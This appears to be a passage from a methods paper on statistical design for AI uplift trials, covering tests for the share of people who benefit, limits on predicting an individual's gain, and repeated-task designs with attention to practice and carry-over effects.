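Someone who tried all four values of $s$ and reported 52% would lose the guarantee of 90% confidence. The combined test accounts for trying several values by comparing the smallest of the four p-values with the smallest p-value in each random redraw. In simulated trials of 100 people, no single value of $s$ was best in every setting, but the combined test always came close to the best one. This makes it a sensible default for an uplift trial, where researchers rarely know in advance whether AI will help many people a little or a few people a lot.

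The analyses above, including the one that gave 50%, ignore that the teacher trial randomized separately at seven sites, with 15 to 54 teachers each. When Kim and colleagues compared teachers only within sites, single statistics gave lower limits of 23% to 28% for the share who benefited, and two versions of the combined test gave 31% and 34%. Their summary says that roughly half of the trained teachers benefited, but the analysis that matches the trial's design gives a lower limit of only about a third. The true share could still be half or more.

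### Predicting one person's gain

These counts don't show which people gained. Zhang and Richardson ask how precisely we could predict the effect on one person from an ideal trial with unlimited participants. Their prediction interval must contain the individual effect for at least 95% of people, no matter how the two potential outcomes are related.

For a task with only success and failure, an individual effect is −1, 0 or 1. If the success rates in both arms are between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% interval runs from −1 to 1, which excludes no possible effect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rates for cell culture were about 69% with LLMs and 55% without. Even if these rates were exact, the LLMs could have turned failure into success for as few as 14% of people or as many as 45%. If it was 45%, they would also have turned success into failure for 31%.

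Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose unaided scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 10, and scores with AI have the same shape but are 10 points higher. Any valid 95% interval for a person's gain must then include every value from −23 to 43 points, even if everyone gained exactly 10. The lower limit is the 5th percentile of the AI scores minus the 95th percentile of the unaided scores, and the upper limit is the 95th percentile of the AI scores minus the 5th percentile of the unaided scores.

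An interval can be narrow when success is rare, but it then leaves out the few people who gain, who matter most in a trial about misuse. Zhang and Richardson simulated a trial of 50,000 people in which a treatment cured 3%, harmed 1% and did nothing for the rest. The average effect was about 2 percentage points, clearly above zero. Yet "no effect" was a valid 95% prediction for an individual, because it was correct for 96% of people.

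Recorded traits sometimes help show who would gain. In another invented trial, 60% of people succeed with the treatment and 20% without it, so the treatment must help at least 40%. In one subgroup, the rates are 95% and 5%, so it must help at least 90%. But dividing that subgroup by a second trait leaves a smaller group with rates of 80% and 20%, where it must help only at least 60%. Knowing more about a person can thus make it less certain that the treatment would help them. Zhang and Richardson mention crossover studies, in which people experience both conditions, as a source of the missing information.

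### Repeated tasks with and without AI

In a repeated-task design, each person does several comparable tasks with AI and several without. This lets researchers separate luck from a person's stable gain, which is how much AI raises their average over many such tasks. With only one task in each condition, a large difference might just mean that the person was lucky with AI or unlucky without it.

Let $D$ be a person's average score with AI minus the same person's average without it, with $m$ tasks in each condition. If luck is independent from task to task, then across people

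$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{stable gain}) + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}{m} ,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances due to luck on a single task with and without AI. Researchers can estimate both from how much each person's scores vary within the same condition, after allowing for task difficulty. Suppose both are 100, each person does four tasks in each condition, and $D$ has a variance of 86. Luck accounts for 200/4 = 50, which leaves 36 for stable gains, an SD of 6 points.

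Skill affects both averages equally, so it cancels out of the formula. This removes the main weakness of comparing arms, because the spread of $D$ still reveals variation in gains when weaker people gain more. It also makes the design much more powerful. With 50 people doing eight tasks each, a one-sided test at the 5% level has about 80% power to detect these stable gains. If researchers instead split 100 people into two arms, gave each person four tasks, and compared the spread of their averages, the power would be only about 22% for the same total number of tasks, assuming that stable differences in skill had an SD of 10 and were unrelated to the gains.

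The design can also be used to estimate each person's gain, although luck makes the estimates imprecise. In the example, stable gains make up 36/86, or 42%, of the variance of $D$, so someone whose difference is 20 points above the average should have a stable gain only about 8 points above it. If gains and luck follow bell curves, a 95% interval for that person's stable gain extends about 9 points either way. To check whether gains are stable, one can calculate each person's gain separately from two halves of the tasks. If they are, people who gain more in one half should tend to gain more in the other.

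### Learning and carry-over

People improve with practice, so doing all the unaided tasks first would make AI look better than it is. Suppose each task raises the score on the next by 3 points. With two unaided tasks followed by two with AI, practice alone produces a difference of 6 points. Alternating the conditions reduces this to 3. Using AI only on the second and third tasks reduces it to zero, because both conditions then have the same average position in the sequence. This last order works only if people improve steadily. Most novices probably learn fastest at the start, so a few practice tasks before the trial would help.

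Randomly giving half the participants one order and half the reverse removes the effect of practice on the average gain, but differences in how fast people learn can still look like differences in how much they gain from AI. A fast learner who uses AI mostly on later tasks will seem to gain a lot from it, while an equally fast learner with the reverse order will seem to gain little.

Carry-over is harder to deal with. Someone who learns a technique from a chatbot can use it on the next task without the chatbot. If AI adds 20 points and the person retains 8 of them on later unaided tasks, the measured gain is 12. People who learn the most from AI may therefore seem to benefit least. A break could let a drug wear off, but it would not reliably make people forget what they learned. Carry-over can also inflate the measured gain if relying on AI makes people worse at working alone.

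Researchers can avoid carry-over from AI to unaided work by having everyone do a block of unaided tasks first. They then randomly assign half the participants to use AI for a second block, while the others continue without it. The group without AI shows how much people improve through practice. The researchers calculate each person's change between blocks and compare the spread of the changes in the two arms, using any of the tests for a difference in spread.

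With four tasks per block, the same luck as before and a variance of 10 in how much people learn, the changes have a variance of 60 without AI and, if stable gains are unrelated to learning, 96 with AI. With 50 people per arm, a one-sided comparison of SDs has about 50% power, less than in the design where everyone uses AI, but the comparison is safer. Stable skill cancels out here too, so larger gains among weaker people can't hide the variation, although a negative correlation between gains and learning still could.

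The tasks should require the same skills without sharing answers, and researchers should randomize which tasks each person does in which block. Laboratory work that takes weeks is too slow to repeat many times, so shorter parts of it would be more practical, such as planning a cloning experiment or working out why a cell culture died.
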